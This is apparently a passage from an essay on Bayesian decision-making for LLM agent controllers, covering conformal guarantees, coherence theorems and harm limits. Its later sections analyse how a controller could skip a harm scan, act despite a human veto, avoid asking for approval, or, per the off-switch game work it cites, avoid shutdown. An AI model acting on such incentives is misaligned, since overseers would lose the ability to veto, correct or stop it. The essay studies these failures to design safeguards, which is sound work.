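On a task with 13,330 possible product labels, the combination chose correctly 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for either method alone, and it called the language model in only 1.5 per cent of steps. The language models had at most 780 million parameters, so a current model would probably do much better alone. The experiment mainly shows that a controller can use a language model's general knowledge early on and then stop calling the model, without estimating a probability for any hidden state. However, the system needs a loss after every decision, and it had over a million decisions to learn from.

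### Planning for the worst case

Minimax control picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first section's coding example with the slow verifier, a minimax controller would never verify, because verifying an incorrect program loses 90 units. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic version that minimises the largest regret, which is the shortfall from what the controller could have earned if it had known the hidden state.

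| Policy | Average regret if the program is correct | Average regret if it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Always verify | 0 | 90 |
| Never verify | 10 | 0 |
| Run the public tests and verify after a pass | 3 | 11 |

Of these three policies, never verifying has the smallest maximum regret, at 10. A controller does better if it runs the tests on a random five out of nine programs and gives up on the rest, because its average regret is then about 6.1 whether the program is correct or not.

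This policy requires the tests' error rates but not the generator's pass rate, which protects the controller if the pass rate is lower than expected. At a pass rate of 30 per cent, the mixture loses 3.1 units per task, while testing every program and verifying after a pass would lose 5.6. At the original 70 per cent, the mixture earns only 0.9 units, compared with 1.6 for testing every program. Minimax control accounts fully for costs, but it can't use the knowledge that most programs are correct. Its choices also match those of a Bayesian whose prior is 0.61, because at that prior testing and giving up are equally good.

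### A guarantee on how often the answer is covered

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and makes the set just large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Si and colleagues combine it with reinforcement learning. Their controller gives each action a score and keeps every action whose score reaches a threshold κ. It might, for example, accept the small model's answer as a candidate and also ask for another round. With four rounds and two models, it can return at most eight answers. The guarantee is

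P(the set contains the correct answer, or neither model ever produces it) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted rate of misses. During training, the method moves the threshold after each question. A miss should lower κ, so that later sets are larger, and a success should raise it slightly. With α at 0.1, a miss moves the threshold nine times as far as a success, so the two balance when one question in ten is a miss. (The printed formula moves κ the other way, which is presumably a misprint.)

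Coverage converges to 1 − α if the questions are independent draws from a fixed population, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the trained policy converges. Even if an adversary chooses the questions, the long-run coverage error approaches zero as the number of questions grows. After training, Si and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on 200 held-out questions. This avoids assuming that training converged, but new questions must still resemble those 200.

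The table shows their results on multi-step questions, with LLaMA 2 7B as the small model and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Costs are totals for all 200 test questions.

| Controller | Cost | Coverage | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o | 18.7 cents | 78.0% | 1.00 |
| Fixed uncertainty thresholds | 9.2 cents | 92.3% | 2.00 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.7 cents | 83.2% | 1.00 |
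| Reinforcement learning, threshold set afterwards | 7.8 cents | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| Threshold and policy trained together | 6.6 cents | 90.2% | 2.35 |

Si and colleagues report savings of 12 to 27 per cent over the two closest alternatives, which also used reinforcement learning and conformal thresholds, and of up to 30 per cent over cost-aware baselines in general. Their tables for the 90 per cent target show a wider range of savings over the cheaper of those two, from 8 to 58 per cent across the four tests.

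The guarantee holds even if the network's scores are badly calibrated, since poor scores make the sets larger or the calls more expensive without lowering coverage. A posterior from a wrong observation model has no such guarantee. However, the guarantee is easier to meet than it sounds, because a question counts as covered when both models are wrong in every round. Two models that were always wrong would therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. Someone must also choose among the answers in a returned set, and the sets in the table averaged more than two answers. When Si and colleagues relaxed the target to 80 per cent, the same controller returned one answer per question, but plain reinforcement learning then did about as well at almost the same cost.

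Coverage is also an average over questions. If a fifth of the questions were hard, a controller could cover 99 per cent of the easy ones and 54 per cent of the hard ones and still reach 90 per cent overall. The guarantee doesn't indicate whether a particular question is easy or hard. The same α also applies whether a wrong answer would waste a minute or bring down a production system. A controller with a calibrated belief could require more certainty before the riskier decision.

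## Should agentic systems be required to be Bayes-consistent?

In *Position*, Papamarkou and colleagues do more than recommend Bayesian control as a useful method. They argue that agentic systems should decide in a Bayes-consistent way. Their case seems to rest on four premises:

- Controllers choose under uncertainty, and different mistakes have different costs.
- A controller that chooses inconsistently is open to exploitation, or follows a policy that another policy beats whatever the facts are.
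- Keeping an explicit belief is a practical way to avoid this.
- The benefit is worth the cost of building and running such a controller.

Few people would dispute that controllers face uncertainty and unequal losses. With the slow verifier, verifying a wrong program loses 90 units, while giving up on a correct one forgoes only 10. Whether Bayesian control is worthwhile is an empirical question, and in the coding study the planning controller gained only about one unit per task where verification took few resources. The case for requiring consistency rather than just good results therefore depends on the claim that inconsistency is harmful, which Papamarkou and colleagues assert but don't derive from a theorem.

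Papamarkou and colleagues are also unclear about how much they are asking for. At one point they write that coherent decision-making requires Bayesian principles, but at another they write only that representing uncertainty over a hidden state is "a feasible approach". The preprint's title is about orchestration, while the title in the conference listing is about the system's decisions. The difference matters because a fixed rule without probabilities could satisfy a requirement on decisions.

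### Their replies to the alternatives

One alternative is to make the language models themselves Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that the system would still face uncertainty about the task and about how serious mistakes would be, so it would still need a component that weighs the two. They acknowledge that future systems with world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, may update beliefs internally, and they limit their claim to today's systems.

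Another option is to keep orchestrating by prompt. Proponents of Bayesian control object that on long tasks, uncertainty accumulates, sources of evidence become correlated, and fixed workflows become hard to design. But correlated evidence is a weak reason to prefer a posterior. A controller that multiplies the likelihood ratios of five copied reviews becomes badly overconfident, while a crude rule that counts only the first review doesn't.

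The argument against reinforcement learning and worst-case methods is that they make it hard to connect uncertainty to utilities. This is most convincing where prices change often, because a controller with an explicit belief can use a new price immediately. Where prices are stable, an engineer can include them in the reward.

They also consider the complaint that a small table of probabilities is an artificial summary of systems with vast, opaque internals. They reply that AlphaGo's internals are complex too, yet it still chooses moves according to an objective. But both players in Go can see the whole board, so AlphaGo never had to maintain a belief about a hidden state. The example therefore supports choosing by an objective more than keeping a posterior.

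### Three theorems about consistency

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, a Dutch book against them always exists. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can be a Dutch book against someone whose odds obey the rules.

A related argument by David Lewis covers updating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the recipe. Suppose the controller from the first section starts at 0.7 and plans to move to 0.9 if the public tests pass, although its own likelihoods imply 0.955. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three bets, each at a price the controller considers fair:

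- 1 unit if the program passes the tests and is correct, for 0.63;
- 0.955 units if it fails the tests, for 0.325;
- 0.055 units if it passes the tests, for 0.036.

The controller has now paid 0.991 units. If the tests fail, it collects 0.955. If they pass, it collects 0.055 on the third bet, and the bookmaker buys back the bet on correctness at the controller's new price of 0.9, for a total of 0.955. The controller loses 0.036 units either way.

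The argument assumes that the controller accepts every bet at the price it considers fair and has announced its faulty rule in advance. It therefore doesn't apply to a controller with no fixed rule, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, or to one that looks at all the bets together and declines the set, an objection that Schwarz describes. Gallow argues that Dutch book arguments for this kind of updating are invalid. The encyclopedia entry concludes only that a Dutch book reveals a defect in how the agent evaluates options, provided that its beliefs and valuations are linked as the argument assumes. Nobody offers bets to a coding controller, so the defect matters in practice only if it also leads to waste.

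Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from an agent's preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists six axioms. Among other things, the agent must be able to rank any two acts (completeness), its preferences must be transitive, and when comparing two acts it must ignore any states in which they have the same outcome (the sure-thing principle). If its preferences satisfy all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

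These conditions don't suit a controller well. It would have to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that delivers a correct program in the state where the program is wrong. The sure-thing principle is reasonable only when acts don't affect how probable the states are, but ordering a rewrite affects whether the program is correct. An engineer would have to redefine the state as something that rewriting doesn't change, such as how the generator would respond to each possible request. The theorem shows that an agent satisfying the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, but not that an agent violating them ends up worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities the theorem yields need not be the agent's real beliefs.

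Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is more useful here because it compares policies. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The table adds a fourth policy to the earlier table of regrets for the coding example with the slow verifier, and shows the priors at which each policy is best.

| Policy | Regret if correct | Regret if incorrect | Priors at which it is best |
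|---|---|---|---|
| Always verify | 0 | 90 | above 0.96 |
| Run the tests, verify after a pass | 3 | 11 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Never verify | 10 | 0 | below 0.61 |
| Run the tests, verify after a failure | 11 | 83 | none |

Verifying only after a failure is inadmissible, since never verifying beats it in both states. Each of the other three policies is best for some prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) summarises the theorem that generalises this pattern. If there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible policy is Bayesian for some prior, and every policy that is Bayesian for a prior giving each state positive probability is admissible.

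The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in each state. The points for all policies and their random mixtures form a convex shape, and the admissible policies lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line touches the shape without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the prior.

With infinitely many states, an admissible policy may not be Bayesian for any prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives conditions under which, for every policy, there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every state: the set of states is compact, each policy's expected loss varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable losses is closed from below. A controller whose hidden state is either pass or fail doesn't need these extra conditions, because it has only two states.

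But the theorem assumes that the utilities and the observation model are given and correct, and it compares policies without counting the computation they require.

### Consistent and still bad

Wald's theorem does not specify the prior, so requiring Bayes-consistency with *some* prior is a weak demand. Verifying every program lost about 69 units per task with Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Lite, yet in the table's example that policy is Bayes-consistent for a controller with a prior of 0.97. Abandoning every task is also Bayes-consistent for any prior below 0.61. A requirement must tie the prior to data to rule out these policies, and it then does so mostly by demanding accuracy rather than consistency.

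Consistency rules out some waste, even when there is no bookmaker to exploit inconsistent choices. Suppose a controller can verify 100 programs a day. It verifies 100 from a generator that is right 30 per cent of the time and skips 100 equally valuable programs from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Swapping them would double the expected number of correct programs found with the same number of checks, so no value placed on a correct program justifies the original choice. An engineer could also fix this without computing a posterior, by verifying programs from the better generator first.

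The opposite complaint is that full consistency demands too much of a system with limited time. A simple rule matched the full planner on Mozilla's failed test jobs with far less modelling. In principle, this result doesn't count against consistency, since any admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior. But Wald's comparison includes policies nobody could compute. Among programs that run in the available time on the available data, the best may be one whose choices fit no single prior. The encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books makes a similar point about people, who may be rational if they manage their opinions well under their constraints, even if those opinions aren't fully coherent.

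### Preferences with gaps

The three theorems also leave room for a controller that can't rank all its options. Writers on AI safety cite several results for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that none of these results establishes the claim. Savage's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch books constrain beliefs but not preferences. Wald's theorem does involve dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

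Suppose a controller can answer a request with an in-house model in either 10 or 20 seconds, or with a more accurate outside model that would see the customer's data. It prefers 10 seconds to 20. But it has no set rate for trading accuracy against privacy, so it has no preference between the outside model and either in-house option. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a controller that was indifferent between the outside model and the 10-second option would prefer the outside model to the 20-second one.

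Such a controller might swap the 10-second option for the outside model, then the outside model for the 20-second option, and end up with a slower version of what it had at the start. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. After giving up the 10-second option, the controller would therefore refuse the 20-second one. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which swaps are coming, this policy prevents every such loss and never makes it act against a preference.

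Some readers replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, it is any result showing that an agent which avoids a particular kind of self-defeat is consistent in a particular way, and several such results exist. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most decision theorists take a middle position, that preferences may have gaps but it should be possible to fill them in without contradiction.

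Thornley seems right about the theorems, but preference gaps are harder to manage when a controller handles many tasks. Suppose it uses the in-house model on one task, although the outside model would have been 10 seconds faster, and then uses the outside model on the next task to save a single second. Swapping the two choices would expose the same amount of data and save 9 seconds. To avoid this, Thornley's policy would have to remember the options from every earlier task and foresee the later ones. A fixed exchange rate between privacy and time would also avoid it, while keeping track of much less. This is a practical argument for complete preferences, though it doesn't show that gaps are irrational.

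### When the probability model is wrong

All these results measure a controller's performance under its own model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds an explicit belief and a POMDP model to a language model, states that none of the method's guarantees hold if the POMDP is misspecified. If the engineer is merely unsure of a critic's error rates, the controller can include them in the hidden state and learn them, but that helps only if the true rates are among the possibilities it considers.

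In 1966 Robert Berk showed that when none of the possibilities under consideration is true, the posterior still settles, as evidence accumulates, on the one that comes closest to predicting the data, measured by average log probability. Suppose a controller gives equal odds to a generator being right 95 or 60 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 85. Its initial expected pass rate is 77.5 per cent, below the 90 per cent at which verification breaks even, so with no critic to call it gives up. After 100 programs, of which 85 were correct, the odds in favour of 95 per cent are about 2,600 to 1. The controller now verifies every program, with an expected gain of 5 units each time, but actually loses 5 on average, so the additional data have made its decisions worse.

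A Beta distribution over all pass rates would have solved this problem, but nobody can list every way a paragraph of text might arise. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that when a model leaves out the true process, Bayesian updating can do worse than settle on the nearest wrong answer. In their regression experiments, the model assumed equal noise at every data point, but some points had none. Standard Bayesian updating favoured needlessly complex curves that predicted badly, even though a simple, good curve was available. Raising the likelihood to a power below one, chosen by how well the model predicted each new point, largely repaired the predictions.

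### Is a tempered controller Bayes-consistent?

Papamarkou and colleagues recommend tempering for the same reason, so it would be odd if their own requirement prohibited it. A tempered likelihood generally isn't a likelihood, because its probabilities don't add up to 1. For the critic that passes 95 per cent of correct programs, an exponent of one half changes the probabilities of a pass and a failure for a correct program from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.975 and 0.224, which add up to about 1.2.

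Yet the tempered updates match those of an ordinary Bayesian who considers the critic less reliable. Tempering changes the likelihood ratio of a pass from 4.75 to 2.2, and that of a failure from 1/16 to 1/4. A critic that passed 85 per cent of correct programs and 39 per cent of wrong ones would have those tempered ratios. A critic with matching ratios always exists when the message is only pass or fail.

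A controller that tempers its updates but not its forecasts can overvalue a critic. Suppose its belief is 0.9 and verification costs 40. Using the original rates, it expects the critic to return a pass with probability 0.875. After tempering, a pass would raise its belief to 0.951 and a failure would lower it to 0.692. It would verify in either case, so the critic is worth nothing. But the average of those two beliefs, weighted by the untempered forecast, is 0.919 instead of 0.9, and the controller counts the difference as a gain. It would therefore pay up to 1.9 units to consult a critic that can't change its decision.

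A tempered controller is therefore Bayes-consistent if it uses the same discounted model to forecast messages and to update its beliefs. Most descriptions of tempering, including the one in *Position*, don't mention this.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker defend tempered updates on other grounds. They start from a loss that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data, and require that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. The resulting update multiplies the prior by the exponential of minus the loss, and a scaled negative log-likelihood is one permitted loss. But the resulting belief is about which parameter value has the lowest expected loss. If a controller is tracking whether a particular program is correct, the argument doesn't ensure that programs with a tempered belief of 0.8 turn out correct 80 per cent of the time, so this still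 has to be checked against outcomes.

### Who sets the utilities

A posterior doesn't determine an action until someone has decided how bad each mistake is. Papamarkou and colleagues want controllers to treat utilities and costs as uncertain too, by giving them priors and updating those from user feedback. They also want users to see only simple controls, such as a confidence threshold.

A confidence threshold implicitly sets the relative utilities of right and wrong deliveries. Delivering a program only when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be correct implies that a wrong delivery is nine times as bad as a right one is good. At 99 per cent, the ratio is 99. A single slider applies the same ratio to a spelling correction and a database migration, and users may not realise that they have chosen this ratio.

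The person who sets the slider may also not bear the loss. A controller can be Bayes-consistent even if its utilities leave out most of the people it affects. A hiring controller, for example, can count the company's loss from rejecting a good applicant and ignore the applicant's. In the earlier routing example, calculating the value of information from the model operator's point of view could send tasks to less capable models.

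Penalties for forbidden actions are also a problem, because a finite penalty works only if the controller is well calibrated at tiny probabilities. Suppose deleting a live database carries a penalty of a million units, and the controller estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a command will do this. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the controller runs the command to gain 5. If the real chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 1,000. Checking calibration at such small probabilities would take an enormous number of labelled cases. An infinite penalty doesn't help, since it would block any action with the slightest chance of harm.

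The simplest alternative is to remove the command from the list of available actions. The controller can still be Bayes-consistent over the remaining actions. This works for actions that software can recognise, but not for a category such as "anything that would expose customer data".

A limit on the probability of harm covers such cases, but it can give the controller a reason not to check for harm. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, the controller's estimate is 0.9 per cent, and the task is worth 10 units. A free scan would flag 80 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A flag raises the estimate to about 13 per cent, which blocks the task. Flags occur 5.7 per cent of the time, so scanning lowers the expected gain from 10 to 9.4, and a controller that counts only the task's value would skip the scan. The earlier proof that free information never lowers the expected gain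 doesn't apply when the permitted actions depend on the controller's belief. An engineer can make the scan compulsory, or count the harm in the controller's objective as well as limiting its probability.

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a more cautious limit in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Papamarkou and colleagues cite as an example of decision-theoretic screening. The guard searches for a plausible hypothesis about the world that predicts harm, rather than averaging over hypotheses.

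| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 20% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

In this invented case, the average chance of harm is 2.8 per cent. A guard that assumes the worst hypothesis with a posterior of at least 5 per cent would use 20 per cent instead. One of the paper's results helps to set the cut-off. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the guard would have to consider every hypothesis above 0.1 per cent, including C, and would assume a 90 per cent chance of harm. This cut-off is safe, but the guard may block a great many harmless actions, and it has no protection if every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

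### Deferring to people

Papamarkou and colleagues treat human feedback as a noisy observation. A controller built this way consults a person only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Suppose an action gains 10 units if it is right and loses 90 if it is wrong, and consulting a reviewer who never errs reduces the gain by 2. If the controller puts the probability that the action is right at 0.95, acting alone gains 5 units on average and asking first gains 7.5. At 0.98, acting alone gains 8 and asking gains 7.8, so the controller acts without asking.

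When the controller rates an action at 0.99, acting without asking a person is correct if that belief is calibrated. If only 90 per cent of such actions are right, acting alone earns nothing on average, while asking would earn 7. The controller therefore stops consulting people in the cases where they would catch its overconfidence.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied the general problem in 2017 as the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is at least as good as the other choices, and strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good. They took this as a reason to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. But a robot that is sure gains nothing by deferring, and if the human makes mistakes, deferring can be worse than deciding alone.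 Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 0.999 to an action being good, and the reviewer vetoes 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones. After a veto the probability is still 0.98 and acting is worth about 8 units, so a controller that treats the veto only as evidence acts anyway.

Later work weakened the result further. Ryan Carey showed that the robot may ignore the human if its prior or its model of the human's values is wrong. In 2024 Andrew Garber and others found that when the robot and the human can each see things the other can't, a robot playing optimally may avoid being switched off even if the human is perfectly rational.

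An engineer can make the veto binding, so that the controller can only stop after a veto. This gives the controller an incentive not to ask for approval, as with the scan, so the engineer also has to specify which actions always need it. Both measures are compatible with Bayes-consistency over the remaining choices, but Bayes-consistency doesn't imply them.

Thornley has proposed a different approach that conflicts with requiring Bayes-consistency. An agent with a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to give anything up to influence the timing. Requiring every agent to have complete preferences would rule out this design.

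### What a requirement could test

Requiring every controller to compute a posterior would admit controllers with badly wrong observation models and exclude ones that follow good fixed rules. Requiring controllers to pass tests of their behaviour would be better, though each test has gaps.

| Requirement | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit posterior, logged with each decision | Decisions that nobody can trace to a stated belief | A wrong observation model; choices that ignore the posterior |
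| Calibration against outcomes | Overconfidence, including from double-counted evidence | A belief that is the same for every program; needless calls |
| No predictable drift in the belief | Systematic over- or under-reaction | A belief that never moves; some wrong likelihoods |
| Same belief whatever the order of the evidence | Too much weight on the first or latest message | Double-counting; wrong likelihoods |
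| Sensible response to prices | Rules that ignore costs | Poor beliefs |
| Utility earned on held-out tasks | Poor results from any cause | Rare disasters; failures under new conditions |

The drift test can miss a large error. In the first section's example, the controller assumes that 90 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones pass the public tests. If the true rates are 80 and 33 per cent, programs still pass 66 per cent of the time, as the controller expects, so its belief doesn't drift. But only 85 per cent of the programs that pass are correct, rather than the 95.5 per cent the controller calculates, and each verification loses about 5 units. A calibration test would usually reveal the error within 100 verified programs.

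*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the more extreme case of a predictor that always uses the observed success rate as its estimate. Under its own predictions, the expected change in that estimate is always zero. But after three successes in three attempts, it assigns zero probability to failure on the next attempt, and a failure would then incur an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts does strictly better at every true rate between 0 and 1. Polson and Zantedeschi also prove that none of four standards for predictive systems, including admissibility and guaranteed coverage, implies another, so an auditor who cares about several of them has to test for each.

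An auditor can test for order effects by replaying stored critic reports on one program in different orders. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same belief every time, even if they are tempered with fixed exponents, but a language model that reads the reports as a transcript may give different beliefs. The test is fair only if the program stayed the same throughout and no critic saw another's report, since otherwise the order is itself informative.

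The price test doesn't require labels or access to the controller's belief. If the price of one call rises and nothing else changes, an optimal policy can't use that call more often on average. Otherwise, swapping the high-price and low-price policies would earn more in total across the two prices, so at least one wasn't optimal. Doubling every price and every reward should not change the policy's choices. The small models that kept querying a failed search tool until the deadline, even after researchers had stated a price per call, would probably do badly on this test. A well-tuned fixed rule would also fail unless its engineer retuned it when prices changed, so the test matters most where prices vary.

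Papamarkou and colleagues ask for benchmarks that measure costs and calibration as well as task success. Because average results can hide overconfidence, they also want the benchmarks to change the mix of tasks and the reliability of the tools partway through, and to include sources that share errors. The benchmarks would also need outcomes for tasks the controller gave up on, so an auditor has to verify a random sample of the rejected programs.
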